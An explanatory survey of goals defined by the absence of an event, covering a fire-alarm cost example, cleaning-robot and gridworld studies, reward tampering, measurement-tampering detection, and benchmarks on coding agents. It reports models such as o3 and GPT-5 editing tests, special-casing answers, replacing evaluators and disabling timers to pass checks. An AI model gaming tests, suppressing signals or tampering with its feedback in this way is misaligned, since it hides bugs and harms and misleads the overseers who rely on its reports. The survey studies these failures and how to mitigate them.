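# Goals defined by the absence of an event, and the incentives they create

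## What it means for a goal to be the absence of an event

An event-absence goal is an objective that an agent meets when some specified, observable event does not happen. Such goals are common at work. A manager may want to receive no complaints, and a programmer may want no tests to fail. Standard examples in AI safety research include a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no dirt and an agent that prefers that nobody press its shutdown button. But an event can fail to happen for many reasons, and the person who set the goal usually had only one in mind.

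Suppose an AI system manages an old office building, and the owner has told it that the fire alarm must not sound. The building has no smoke detectors, so the bell rings only when a tenant notices a fire and breaks the glass at a call point. The fire is the underlying harm, the bad outcome that the event should indicate. The ringing of the bell is the signal, the observable event that determines the agent's score. The tenant is an observer, a person or device that can produce the signal. The system can repair faulty wiring that might start a fire, disconnect the bell, or lock the tenants out. All three keep the bell from ringing, but only the repair makes a fire less likely. Disconnecting the bell is signal suppression, which means preventing the signal while leaving the underlying harm in place.

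### Agents, rewards and incentives

The usual language for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical score. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines by five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward is a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Some models instead use a time horizon, a fixed number of steps after which nothing more counts. A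 policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and it may choose among actions at random with set probabilities. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

The building manager has a reason to think about the bell even if nobody tells them to. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) write that a goal and an environment together induce secondary objectives, which they call incentives. An agent has an incentive to do something if doing it scores better on the agent's objective, even if the agent lacks the ability or disposition to do it.

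In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a variable has "value of control" if the agent could score higher by setting it at will. It can carry an "instrumental control incentive" only if the agent's decision affects the variable and the variable affects the score. Lightning has value of control for the building manager, since fewer strikes would mean fewer alarms, but the manager can't affect the weather. The manager can affect the bell's wiring, which affects the score, so the wiring can carry an instrumental control incentive. If the score depended on fires instead of ringing, the manager's only reason to touch the wiring would be to keep it working, because a working bell brings the fire brigade. This analysis shows which incentives are possible, but comparing their strength requires the exact form of the goal and some numbers.

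### Four ways to write the goal

"The alarm must not sound" could mean at least four things to an agent that maximises a score.

The simplest reading is pure minimisation, which means choosing the policy that makes the event as unlikely as possible. Nothing else counts, including money and the tenants' convenience.

A second reading gives the agent a task, such as running the building cheaply, and limits the probability of the event. Engineers write this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], while keeping expected cost, E[Σ γᵗcₜ], at or below a limit d. Here r is the reward, c the cost and γ the discount factor. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the version with a fixed horizon and no discounting, and calls a policy feasible if its expected total cost stays within the limit. Let the cost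 be 1 when the alarm sounds and 0 otherwise. If the alarm can sound only once, the expected cost in that version is the probability that it sounds. If it can sound repeatedly, the expected cost is the average number of soundings. A much stricter variant requires the cost to stay below its limit at every step.

One can also drop the limit and subtract a penalty from the score whenever the event happens. This is closely related to setting a limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the standard method for solving the constrained problem, which replaces the limit with a multiplier λ and has the agent maximise r − λc. The algorithm raises λ while the agent is above the limit and lowers it while the agent is below. Under suitable conditions, λ settles at a value where the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution. In practice, the designer has to choose a tolerable frequency when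 setting a limit, and how heavily to weigh each alarm against everything else when setting a penalty.

The remaining reading forbids the agent only from causing the event. This requires a definition of causing, and the common approach is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures the harm an action does as the loss in someone's welfare relative to a default action. Its example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Mortality is 20% with either treatment, so an agent that looks only at deaths cannot tell them apart. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of those killed by the second would have survived untreated, so the second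 harms one patient in ten.

Whether an idle building manager causes alarms depends on the default. If the default is to do nothing, an idle manager causes none. If the default is to do what a competent caretaker would do, such as repairing wiring, an idle manager causes some. Richens and colleagues suggest different defaults for different cases, comparing a medicine with a placebo but a negligent doctor with standard clinical practice.

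### Preventing and not causing

The distinction between preventing an event and not causing it is older than this mathematics. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave it a well-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which are limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. The rival view makes it a goal to minimize violations of those same rights, whoever commits them.

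The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes a case in which a goal of minimising killings and a side constraint against killing lead to different actions. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop this only by killing B, who has done nothing. If A's goal is to minimise killings, A kills B, since one killing is fewer than three, but if A is under a side constraint, A does not. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) recounts Nozick's own example of a mob about to go on a rampage. He held that one may not violate an innocent person's rights to prevent the rampage.

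Many philosophers have found it puzzling that someone who cares about how bad killing is would accept three killings in place of one. This puzzle is called the paradox of deontology. Nozick replied that the reason for not killing B is that B is a separate person with one life to lead, and others may not use that life as a tool, even for a good end. That reason has nothing to do with keeping the total number of killings down. The person who refuses to kill also doesn't face two conflicting duties. *Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that on Nozick's view a sheriff in such a case must not kill and has no matching duty to stop others from killing.

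It is harder to say how absolute the constraint should be. Nozick left open a possible exception for averting "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) calls his discussion brilliant but faults it for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". An objective can also discourage harm without forbidding it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) subtracts from the score a weight times the probability that an action leaves a person worse off than a reference action would. In its four-patient example, surgery at both of two stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but the average rate of harm is one half. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves that rate. A large enough weight favours the second plan, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh the penalty for harm. A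 side constraint in Nozick's sense doesn't allow this trade-off, and the University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019) points out that it binds an agent even when respecting it now means that the same agent will violate it many times later.

Anthropic uses this structure for a few absolute prohibitions on its Claude models, more for engineering reasons than because of a moral theory like Nozick's. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) prohibits Claude from ever assisting an attack with biological weapons, but states that this is not an instruction to prevent such attacks. It acknowledges that Claude should not undermine human oversight even if doing so would stop someone else's attack. Anthropic accepts this serious drawback for the sake of predictability. The document also notes that because the prohibitions restrict only Claude's own actions, Claude can always satisfy all of them at once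 by refusing to act, though refusal may have other drawbacks.

An agent that has to prevent something has no such safe option. It is responsible for every cause of the event, including other people and the weather. Inaction also counts against it, as in the law from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, cited by Richens and colleagues, that forbids robots to injure people or to stand idle while people get hurt. The task has no natural end, because some small probability of the event nearly always remains, and more knowledge, money or control over other people would reduce it further.

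A self-driving car hemmed in by traffic on all sides can do nothing to rule out a crash, and a car that avoided every such position would have to stay in the parking lot, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) observe in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They therefore replace the goal "never be involved in an accident" with "never cause one". This requires more than passivity, because the car must also allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They aim for rules that would prevent all accidents if every driver followed them. *Do no harm* (2024) takes a similar approach in reinforcement learning. If an agent starts in a state where breaking a safety limit may be unavoidable, it is unclear how much to penalise it, so the paper proposes limiting the harm the agent itself adds.

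### The fire alarm in numbers

Suppose the alarm will sound within the year with probability 0.20 if the manager does nothing. The manager can choose one of three measures. Repairing the wiring costs 5 and lowers the probability to 0.05. Disconnecting the bell costs 1 and lowers it to 0.001 rather than zero, because somebody might reconnect the bell. Locking out everyone who could trip the alarm costs 3 and lowers it to 0.01. Assume also that tenants never raise a false alarm, so the probability of a fire is 0.20 without the repair and 0.05 with it, and that the other two measures don't change the fire risk. The last two columns add the cost of each measure to a penalty of 100 times the relevant probability.

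| Measure | Price | Probability of alarm | Total cost, penalty on the alarm | Total cost, penalty on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.20 | 20 | 20 |
| Repair the wiring | 5 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| Disconnect the bell | 1 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Lock people out | 3 | 0.01 | 4 | 23 |

When the penalty applies to the alarm, disconnecting the bell scores best by a wide margin, and locking people out comes second. When it applies to the fire instead, the repair scores best, and both disconnecting the bell and locking people out score worse than doing nothing.

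Disconnecting is also the best choice under pure minimisation, because it gives the lowest probability of an alarm, 0.001. It is the best single action under a limit of 0.05 too, since the repair just meets that limit but disconnecting meets it for a fifth of the price. An agent that can randomise could do slightly better by disconnecting the bell with probability about 0.75 and otherwise doing nothing, which brings the overall chance of an alarm to exactly 0.05 at an average price of 0.75. The multiplier that matches this limit is about 5, the penalty at which doing nothing and disconnecting have the same total cost.

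No penalty on the alarm, however heavy, can make repair a better choice than disconnecting, because repair costs more to begin with and leaves a higher chance of an alarm. Disconnecting is better by 8.9 at a penalty of 100 and by 53 at a penalty of 1,000.

A longer horizon also favors disconnecting the bell. The figures can be read as hazard rates, meaning the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The probability that the alarm sounds at least once in ten years is then 0.89 if the manager does nothing, 0.40 after the repair and 0.01 with the bell disconnected. If each measure is paid for once and the penalty of 100 applies only to the first alarm, the expected total cost without discounting is about 45 for the repair and about 2 for disconnecting the bell.

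The instruction "Do not cause the alarm to sound" creates different incentives. With inaction as the default, doing nothing complies and takes no effort, so the manager has no reason to tamper with the bell. It also has no reason to repair the wiring, so the risk of fire stays at 0.20, which is presumably not what the owner wanted. If the manager's own work could set off the alarm, the incentive to suppress the signal returns, unless the rule also covers causing fires or tampering with the bell. For example, a manager that has to weld a pipe could disconnect the bell first and then weld without ever causing the alarm to sound.

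Raising the cost of the evasions does favour the repair. Suppose the bell is sealed in a box and inspected, and locking people out is made equally troublesome, so that each evasion costs 12. Under the penalty of 100 on the alarm, disconnecting the bell then totals 12.1 and locking people out totals 13, so the repair is best at 10. Under this penalty, the repair is best whenever disconnecting costs more than 9.9 and locking out costs more than 9. The repair is also best under the limit of 0.05, at 5 against 12. Under pure minimisation, the higher costs change nothing because cost isn't part of that score.

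These thresholds change with the penalty. At a penalty of 1,000, the repair costs 55 in total and disconnecting a bell in its sealed box costs 13, so the manager goes back to disconnecting it. If the owner raises the penalty without also strengthening the box, the box no longer deters the manager.

### What to ask of such a goal

One can identify the main incentives in any goal of this kind by asking whether it rewards hiding the signal, controlling the observers, ending exposure to the event (the situation in which the event could occur), or acquiring resources.

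With the original costs in the alarm example, every formulation except "do not cause" creates an incentive for hiding, and that one does too if the manager's own work might set off the bell. Under the penalty, locking out the observers is also better than making the repair or doing nothing, but the manager would not choose it while disconnecting the bell is cheaper. The manager could also end exposure, such as by demolishing the building. This reduces the probability to zero, so under pure minimisation it ranks above every option in the table. Under the penalty, the manager would choose it only if it cost less than 1.1.

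How many resources the manager has reason to use depends almost entirely on how the owner wrote the goal. Once the bell is disconnected, there is still a 0.001 chance that someone reconnects it. Under the limit of 0.05, the manager gains nothing by reducing that chance. Under the penalty of 100, eliminating it is worth at most 0.1. Under pure minimisation, posting a guard beside the bell to lower the chance from 0.001 to 0.0009 improves the score, no matter how much the guard costs.

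## A cleaning robot rewarded when no dirt is seen

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning the office, but also by closing its eyes, covering a mess with something opaque, or hiding when people are around so that they can't tell it about a new one. The dirt is the underlying harm, a sighting of dirt is the signal, and the observers are the robot's camera and the office staff.

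The designer wants to reward the robot for a clean office, but the robot can only judge cleanliness through imperfect perception, so the designer bases the reward on how many messes it sees. Amodei and colleagues note that some reward defined on the robot's actions and observations always matches the true goal, but it usually depends on events far in the past and is too complicated to use. Capping the reward doesn't help, because a cap makes rare, enormous rewards less attractive, while a robot that closes its eyes collects only the ordinary maximum.

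*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) supports this last point with an experiment on capped rewards. Its agents had to fetch a key and open a door in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of square cells. Part of their reward came from keeping simulated needs low, up to a cap, and they had an extra action for tampering. The trained agents collected 93–96% of the capped part but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. Their total reward was less than half of what the best door-opening runs earned, so tampering did not even maximize their own reward.

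### A grid with a rug and a bin

Researchers often study such robots in gridworlds. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent learns from a visible reward, but the researchers judge it by a separate performance score that it never observes. *Parenting* (2019) describes a garden where an agent should water dry plants, but stepping into a bucket of water makes the whole garden look green. An agent that counts green cells therefore has an incentive to step into the bucket.

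Osei (2026) built a gridworld version of the cleaning robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. In the 5 by 5 grid, four cells hold dirt, one holds a disposal bin, and the other 20 are empty. In each of 40 steps, the robot can move to a neighbouring cell, vacuum, or cover. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell or, at the bin, drops the dirt the robot is carrying. The robot can carry only one unit at a time. Covering lays a rug over the dirt. The sensor score is the number of cells that are empty or covered, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true score is the number of units that reach the bin, which is at most 4.

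Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered any dirt it stood on averaged a sensor score of 24.0 and a true score of 0. A policy that always carried dirt to the bin averaged a sensor score of 23.9 and a true score of 3.6, so the sensor score barely distinguishes a clean floor from one with four rugs on it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a precise test for whether a stand-in score is hackable. In its cleaning-robot example, the stand-in is hackable if it ranks one set of cleaned rooms above another while the true reward ranks them strictly the other way. By this test, the sensor score in Osei's grid is hackable, because it ranks covering all four units (24) above delivering three and ignoring the fourth (23), while the true score ranks them the other way (0 and 3).

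Osei then trained a deep Q-network for 500 episodes on one fixed layout. This neural network estimates the future reward from each available action. The reward was the change in the sensor score plus a small bonus for approaching the next target. This type of bonus speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The trained agent covered two units of dirt and delivered none.

The sensor score rises as soon as the robot lifts or covers a unit. Delivering the unit to the bin adds nothing to the score and only frees the robot to lift another. Covering takes one action and needs no trip. Because Osei's discount factor is 0.95, a gain ten steps later counts for only about 60% as much, so covering scores better even when the robot has time to deliver everything.

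### The accounting identity

Osei's remedy subtracts 1 from the robot's score each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it still carries dirt at the last step. Each unit of dirt then has four possible outcomes at the end of the episode.

| What happens to the unit | Sensor gain | True gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
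| The robot lifts it but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the sensor gain equals the true gain plus the cost. Summing over the four units gives S = T + C for the whole episode, where S is the total sensor gain, T the number of units delivered and C the total cost. The cost is therefore the amount by which the sensor gain overstates the robot's work.

During training, Osei subtracts λ times the cost from the sensor gain, as in the penalty method for constrained problems. If we ignore discounting and the bonus for approaching targets, the identity gives S − λC = T − (λ − 1)C. At λ = 1, the penalised score equals the true score. Osei used λ = 2, which makes the penalised score T − C, so a robot that covers a unit does worse than one that leaves it alone.

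The identity also guarantees that T is at least S − K in every episode if the designer prevents the robot's cost from ever exceeding K. Osei proves this but did not train an agent under such a hard limit. The guarantee limits how misleading the sensor score can be, but it doesn't ensure that any cleaning happens, because an idle robot meets it with S, T and C all at zero.

One of the reported results is inconsistent with the identity. The agent trained on the sensor alone started with 20 clean cells and gained 2, so its final sensor score should be 22, but Osei reports 23. The score would be 23 if the robot had also lifted a unit and kept it. That would fit the paper's statement that this agent found two exploits, but the cost would then be 3, and the paper reports 2. The error doesn't affect the main finding, since the agent delivered nothing either way, but it does affect the claim that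 this agent and the penalised one reached the same sensor score. If 22 is right, the agent that gamed the sensor scored slightly lower on it than the penalised agent.

### What the fix achieved

The penalised agent covered nothing and delivered 2 of the 4 units. Its sensor gain was 3 and its cost was 1, so it must have ended the episode still holding a unit. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandonment, which these totals contradict. The paper attributes the unfinished work to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid, and the robot may have run out of time.

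Discounting also weakens the penalty for keeping a unit, because that penalty arrives only at step 40. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 39 steps away counts as about 0.27, while lifting the unit brings an immediate gain of 1. The network's input doesn't include the time, so the agent can't adjust its behavior as the last step approaches. Discounting doesn't weaken the penalty for covering, which arrives immediately.

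The penalty probably explains much of the drop in covering, because covering now lowers the agent's reward, but it may not explain the whole improvement. The penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations by an honest policy. These demonstrations matter because random exploration easily finds the cover action but seldom finds the whole sequence of lifting, carrying and dropping. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's true score fell back toward that of the agent without the fix. This suggests that much of the delivering was due to the demonstrations. Isolating the penalty's effect would require training one agent with demonstrations but no penalty and another with the penalty but no demonstrations, for equally long. Osei reports neither, and the results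 come from a single layout.

The bigger limitation is that the designer had to know both exploits beforehand, since the cost has a separate term for each. If the robot could also sweep dirt behind the bin, the sensor score would rise without adding to the cost, and the identity would fail. The designer also needs some way to detect covering, which the cheap sensor can't do. Although Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true score in training, subtracting the cost from the sensor gain gives the true gain, so the training signal already contains that information. The fix works because the designer can measure the harm, which is usually the hard part in a real office.

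### Two paths to the same reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to work out where such incentives come from. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides. Two chains of solid arrows matter for the cleaning robot:

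- action → dirt → sighting of dirt → reward
- action → sighting of dirt → reward

Cleaning prevents sightings of dirt by removing the dirt. The robot can also prevent them by closing its eyes or laying a rug over the dirt, both of which leave the dirt in place.

The sighting of dirt lies on both chains, so it can carry an instrumental control incentive, like the bell's wiring in the fire alarm example. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues say an agent has this incentive over a variable if its choice of action would still change the expected reward when the action could affect the reward only through that variable and everything else stayed the same.

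The robot has an incentive to suppress the signal only if some action makes sightings less likely without removing dirt, and the extra reward outweighs any loss from taking that action. The chains alone don't show whether the incentive exists, because the effect along an arrow may be zero.

One disadvantage of closing its eyes is that the robot can't see where it is going. If it needs its camera for anything else that earns reward, it has some reason to keep its view clear. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. In Osei's grid, for example, the network's input distinguishes a covered cell from an empty one, but the sensor score is the same for both. The robot can therefore distort the score without losing any information.

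### Scoring the harm instead of the signal

A possible remedy, also based on the diagrams, is to remove the sighting from every chain that leads to reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system may have an incentive to change users' opinions, since some opinions make clicks easier to get. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts, changing users' opinions no longer raises the score. This works only if the model predicts what users would click on with their original opinions. If the predictions also account for how earlier posts changed the users, the incentive returns.

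The designer would score the cleaning robot on how much dirt probably remains, given everything the robot has seen and done. Everitt and colleagues call this a belief-based reward and credit the idea to Bill Hibbard. If the robot sees four messes and closes its eyes, it still has every reason to believe that there are four messes, so only cleaning them up would increase its reward.

Whether the robot has a reason to avoid looking depends on how it is scored. Suppose it estimates that an unvisited room is dirty with probability 0.5, and it loses points in proportion to that probability. If it looks, the probability becomes 0 or 1 with equal chance, which averages 0.5, so it gains nothing by refusing to look. But if the designer counts a room as clean whenever the probability of dirt is below 0.6, the robot again has a reason not to look, because an unvisited room always passes, while looking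 reveals dirt half the time, which the robot then has to clean.

Belief-based rewards also require that the robot's observations sometimes reveal whether the floor is clean, or its beliefs will contain nothing useful about dirt. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. In a neural network, a belief is a list of numbers. Everitt and colleagues give the example of one model that represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the robot from one code to the other, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

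The robot must also plan with its current model of the world. If its reward depended on what its future self believed, it could get more reward by corrupting those beliefs. An agent that plans as if it will keep its current model has no incentive to influence later versions of that model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

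Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward based on the full record of what the robot did and saw. If some predictable course of action reliably does the job, a reward function can reward the robot only while it follows that course. This proves that a safe reward exists, but a designer who already knew the right actions could program them directly.

### When tampering is likely

In most simulations, the agent can't interfere with the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulator without this protection. The agent moves around a three-dimensional room collecting apples, and its reward is the distance between two blocks in the same room, measured along one direction. A supervisor program sets the distance, but the agent can pick up a block and carry it away.

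An ordinary reinforcement learner went for the blocks and ignored the apples, because moving a block changed the reading by far more than the apples were worth. An agent that imitated demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice about the value of each action and tried to maximise that advice one step at a time. It collected apples as intended until it happened to stand next to a block, which it then picked up.

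That behaviour shows the limits of making agents short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the agent looks only a short way ahead, while an overseer rewards actions that seem sensible for the longer term. In one test, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends once a camera detects a box going in. The agent can score more than once by first blocking the camera with a box. In a reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) found a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with an ideal overseer. Blocking the camera earns extra reward only several steps later, so a short-sighted agent has no reason to do it. But a robot that closes its eyes benefits at once, so preventing this would depend almost entirely on the overseer's judgement.

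Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to become more likely as agents become more capable, unless designers deliberately remove the incentive. They also stress that an agent that issues high-level commands may be able to corrupt its feedback with a single command, even if carrying out that command takes many small steps.

How closely the task and the feedback are entangled also matters. A robot that has to talk to the person who rates it can hardly avoid influencing the ratings. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes the opposite case, a simulated robot arm that could earn an unintended bonus of 50 by keeping its tip inside a small region for 15 steps. Random movement was very unlikely to uncover the bonus, and agents typically found it only when the real target happened to lie in the same region.

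Designers can make tampering harder by keeping the feedback out of the agent's reach, for example with a ceiling camera whose recordings the robot can't alter. They can also train the robot only on data collected beforehand, so nothing it does affects the feedback it learns from. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the second protection would last, because they expect real systems to alternate between acting, collecting data and learning.

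Tampering earns more reward if its effects last. A robot that breaks the camera collects reward at every later step without doing anything more. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents that rewrite the software around them. Later versions inherit the changes, so corrupted checks can persist and accumulate.

### Whether several sensors help

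A designer could add more sensors and score the robot by the least favourable reading. In Osei's grid, a scale under the bin would be enough. A robot that covered all four units would raise the sensor score by 4, but the scale would still read zero.

How much extra sensors help depends on whether one action can defeat them all. If the robot has to fool three cameras separately, and each attempt has an independent 0.1 probability of success, it fools all three with probability 0.001. But if it can switch off the lights, three cameras are no better than one. Amodei and colleagues similarly warn that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards together. Sensors that fail independently in normal use may still share a weakness that an agent can find.

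Several sensors can also help people notice tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the appearance of a good outcome. It notes that a failed attempt may leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras that watch a diamond, the two recordings will conflict, which cannot happen with a single yes-or-no sensor.

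Four datasets were built to test whether this helps. One contains short computer programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault, while three checks measure whether the diamond is still there. Sometimes all three checks pass although the diamond is gone. A detector has to tell these cases from real successes without any labelled examples of successful tampering. One method trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, in the hope that it will also react to cases where tampering falsified every measurement.

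On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a detector trained on the correct answers. On a dataset about whether computer code was correct, no method beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues point out that wrong code often passes some tests and fails others by accident, so disagreement between tests is not strong evidence of tampering. The experiments also used fixed examples, and no agent was trying to get past the detectors.

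Later work has not produced a dependable detector. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They looked for unusual internal activity when the models used the faulty rule. Their best detector for one model had, on average, a 94% chance of ranking a faulty case as more suspicious than a normal one, but the same method reached only 79% for another model. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and detection became harder on most tasks when they used a wider range of names. This suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the names when the range was narrower.

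Roger and colleagues note that using a detector in training gives the agent an incentive to avoid leaving evidence, so training may produce many cases of complete tampering and very few of the partial failures from which a detector could learn. They suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering by hand, or train a separate model to tamper in a safer setting. Without such measures, "the sensors must not disagree" becomes another goal defined by the absence of an event, which the robot can meet by fooling all the sensors.

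## Coding agents told that no test may fail

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and submit a finished program. Developers train and judge such agents largely with automatic tests. A unit test runs a small part of a program on a known input and compares the result with a required value. A test of a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, might require it to classify 7 as prime. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes a program, a script runs the tests, and the agent earns reward if none fails. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects, similarly scores an agent by running tests on the files it leaves behind.

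"No test fails" is a goal defined by the absence of an event. The underlying harm is a bug, the signal is a failing test or an error message, and the observer is the tests and the script that runs them. These are files, often in the same folder as the agent's own work, and the agent can usually read them and sometimes change them.

Suppose the prime-number function wrongly rejects 7. The agent can make the failure disappear in at least four ways.

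| Action | Example | Is the bug gone? | Do write-protected tests prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | Correct the faulty division loop | Yes | No |
| Special-case the test | Add a line that returns "prime" for 7 | Only for 7 | No |
| Edit the test | Require that 7 not be prime | No | Yes |
| Swallow the error | Make the check return success whatever happens | No | Only if the agent has to change a protected file |

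### An early case

Automatic search found such shortcuts long before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a program-repair system, makes random changes to a faulty program, keeps the variants that pass the most tests, and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes several examples. In one project, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of reference files. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring script, with nothing left to compare, gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others. In another project, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept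 forever, since a sleeping program uses none.

A loophole in the score and a search through many variants are enough to explain GenProg's behaviour, because it has no representation of what a programmer wants. The behaviour of language models is harder to explain because they can read the instructions.

### Tests that contradict the task

Measuring how often language models take such shortcuts normally requires judging, case by case, whether a pass was honest. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this by making an honest pass impossible. They took 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version of a task, one required value is wrong, such as 3 where the task description implies 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it.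 For SWE-bench, they discarded any task whose altered tests still passed with the original bug fix or with no change to the code.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description. Any pass therefore means the agent took a shortcut, which Zhong and colleagues count as cheating.

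GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Part of the gap between the benchmarks may come from the setup, since agents had a full set of tools on SWE-bench but could only submit code on LiveCodeBench, where they couldn't edit the tests. Agents generally cheated more when they had more tools. On SWE-bench, they also cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones.

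The methods differed by developer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix that included special-casing and two subtler methods, which were counting calls to a function so that it returned a different answer the second time and redefining what "equal" means. When a test required one error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string. *ImpossibleBench* has no separate category for swallowed errors, but this method is close to one because the comparison can no longer fail.

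These percentages measure what an agent does when it has no honest way to pass the tests, so they are weak evidence of how often it cheats in everyday work. The one-off tasks are also somewhat ambiguous, because a programmer who finds that a test contradicts the description might reasonably conclude that the description is out of date. The conflicting tasks don't allow that explanation, since no sensible program returns two different answers to the same question.

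### Cheating on ordinary tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the same behaviour on tasks that agents could solve honestly. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high score in any way the designer did not intend. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and o3 reward hacked in every run of one task. METR suspects the rate was higher partly because agents on RE-Bench could see the whole scoring function.

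Some of o3's methods went well beyond special-casing. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, it searched the scoring program's running functions for the correct answer and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time. In a contest-programming task, it clearly swallowed the error by replacing the evaluator with a stand-in that always returned success.

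People attempting the same tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. That count somewhat understates how much people cheated, because they had simpler ways to do it, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

### Results from 2026

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench half of *ImpossibleBench*. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), while Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Every cheat was a special case on a one-off task. None of the agents left an edited test behind, although they could write to the test file. The older Claude models mostly edited tests, but those figures come from SWE-bench, so the tasks may explain the difference.

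Laboratories now run similar tests themselves and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a hack rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems and 45.0% for Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described that model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

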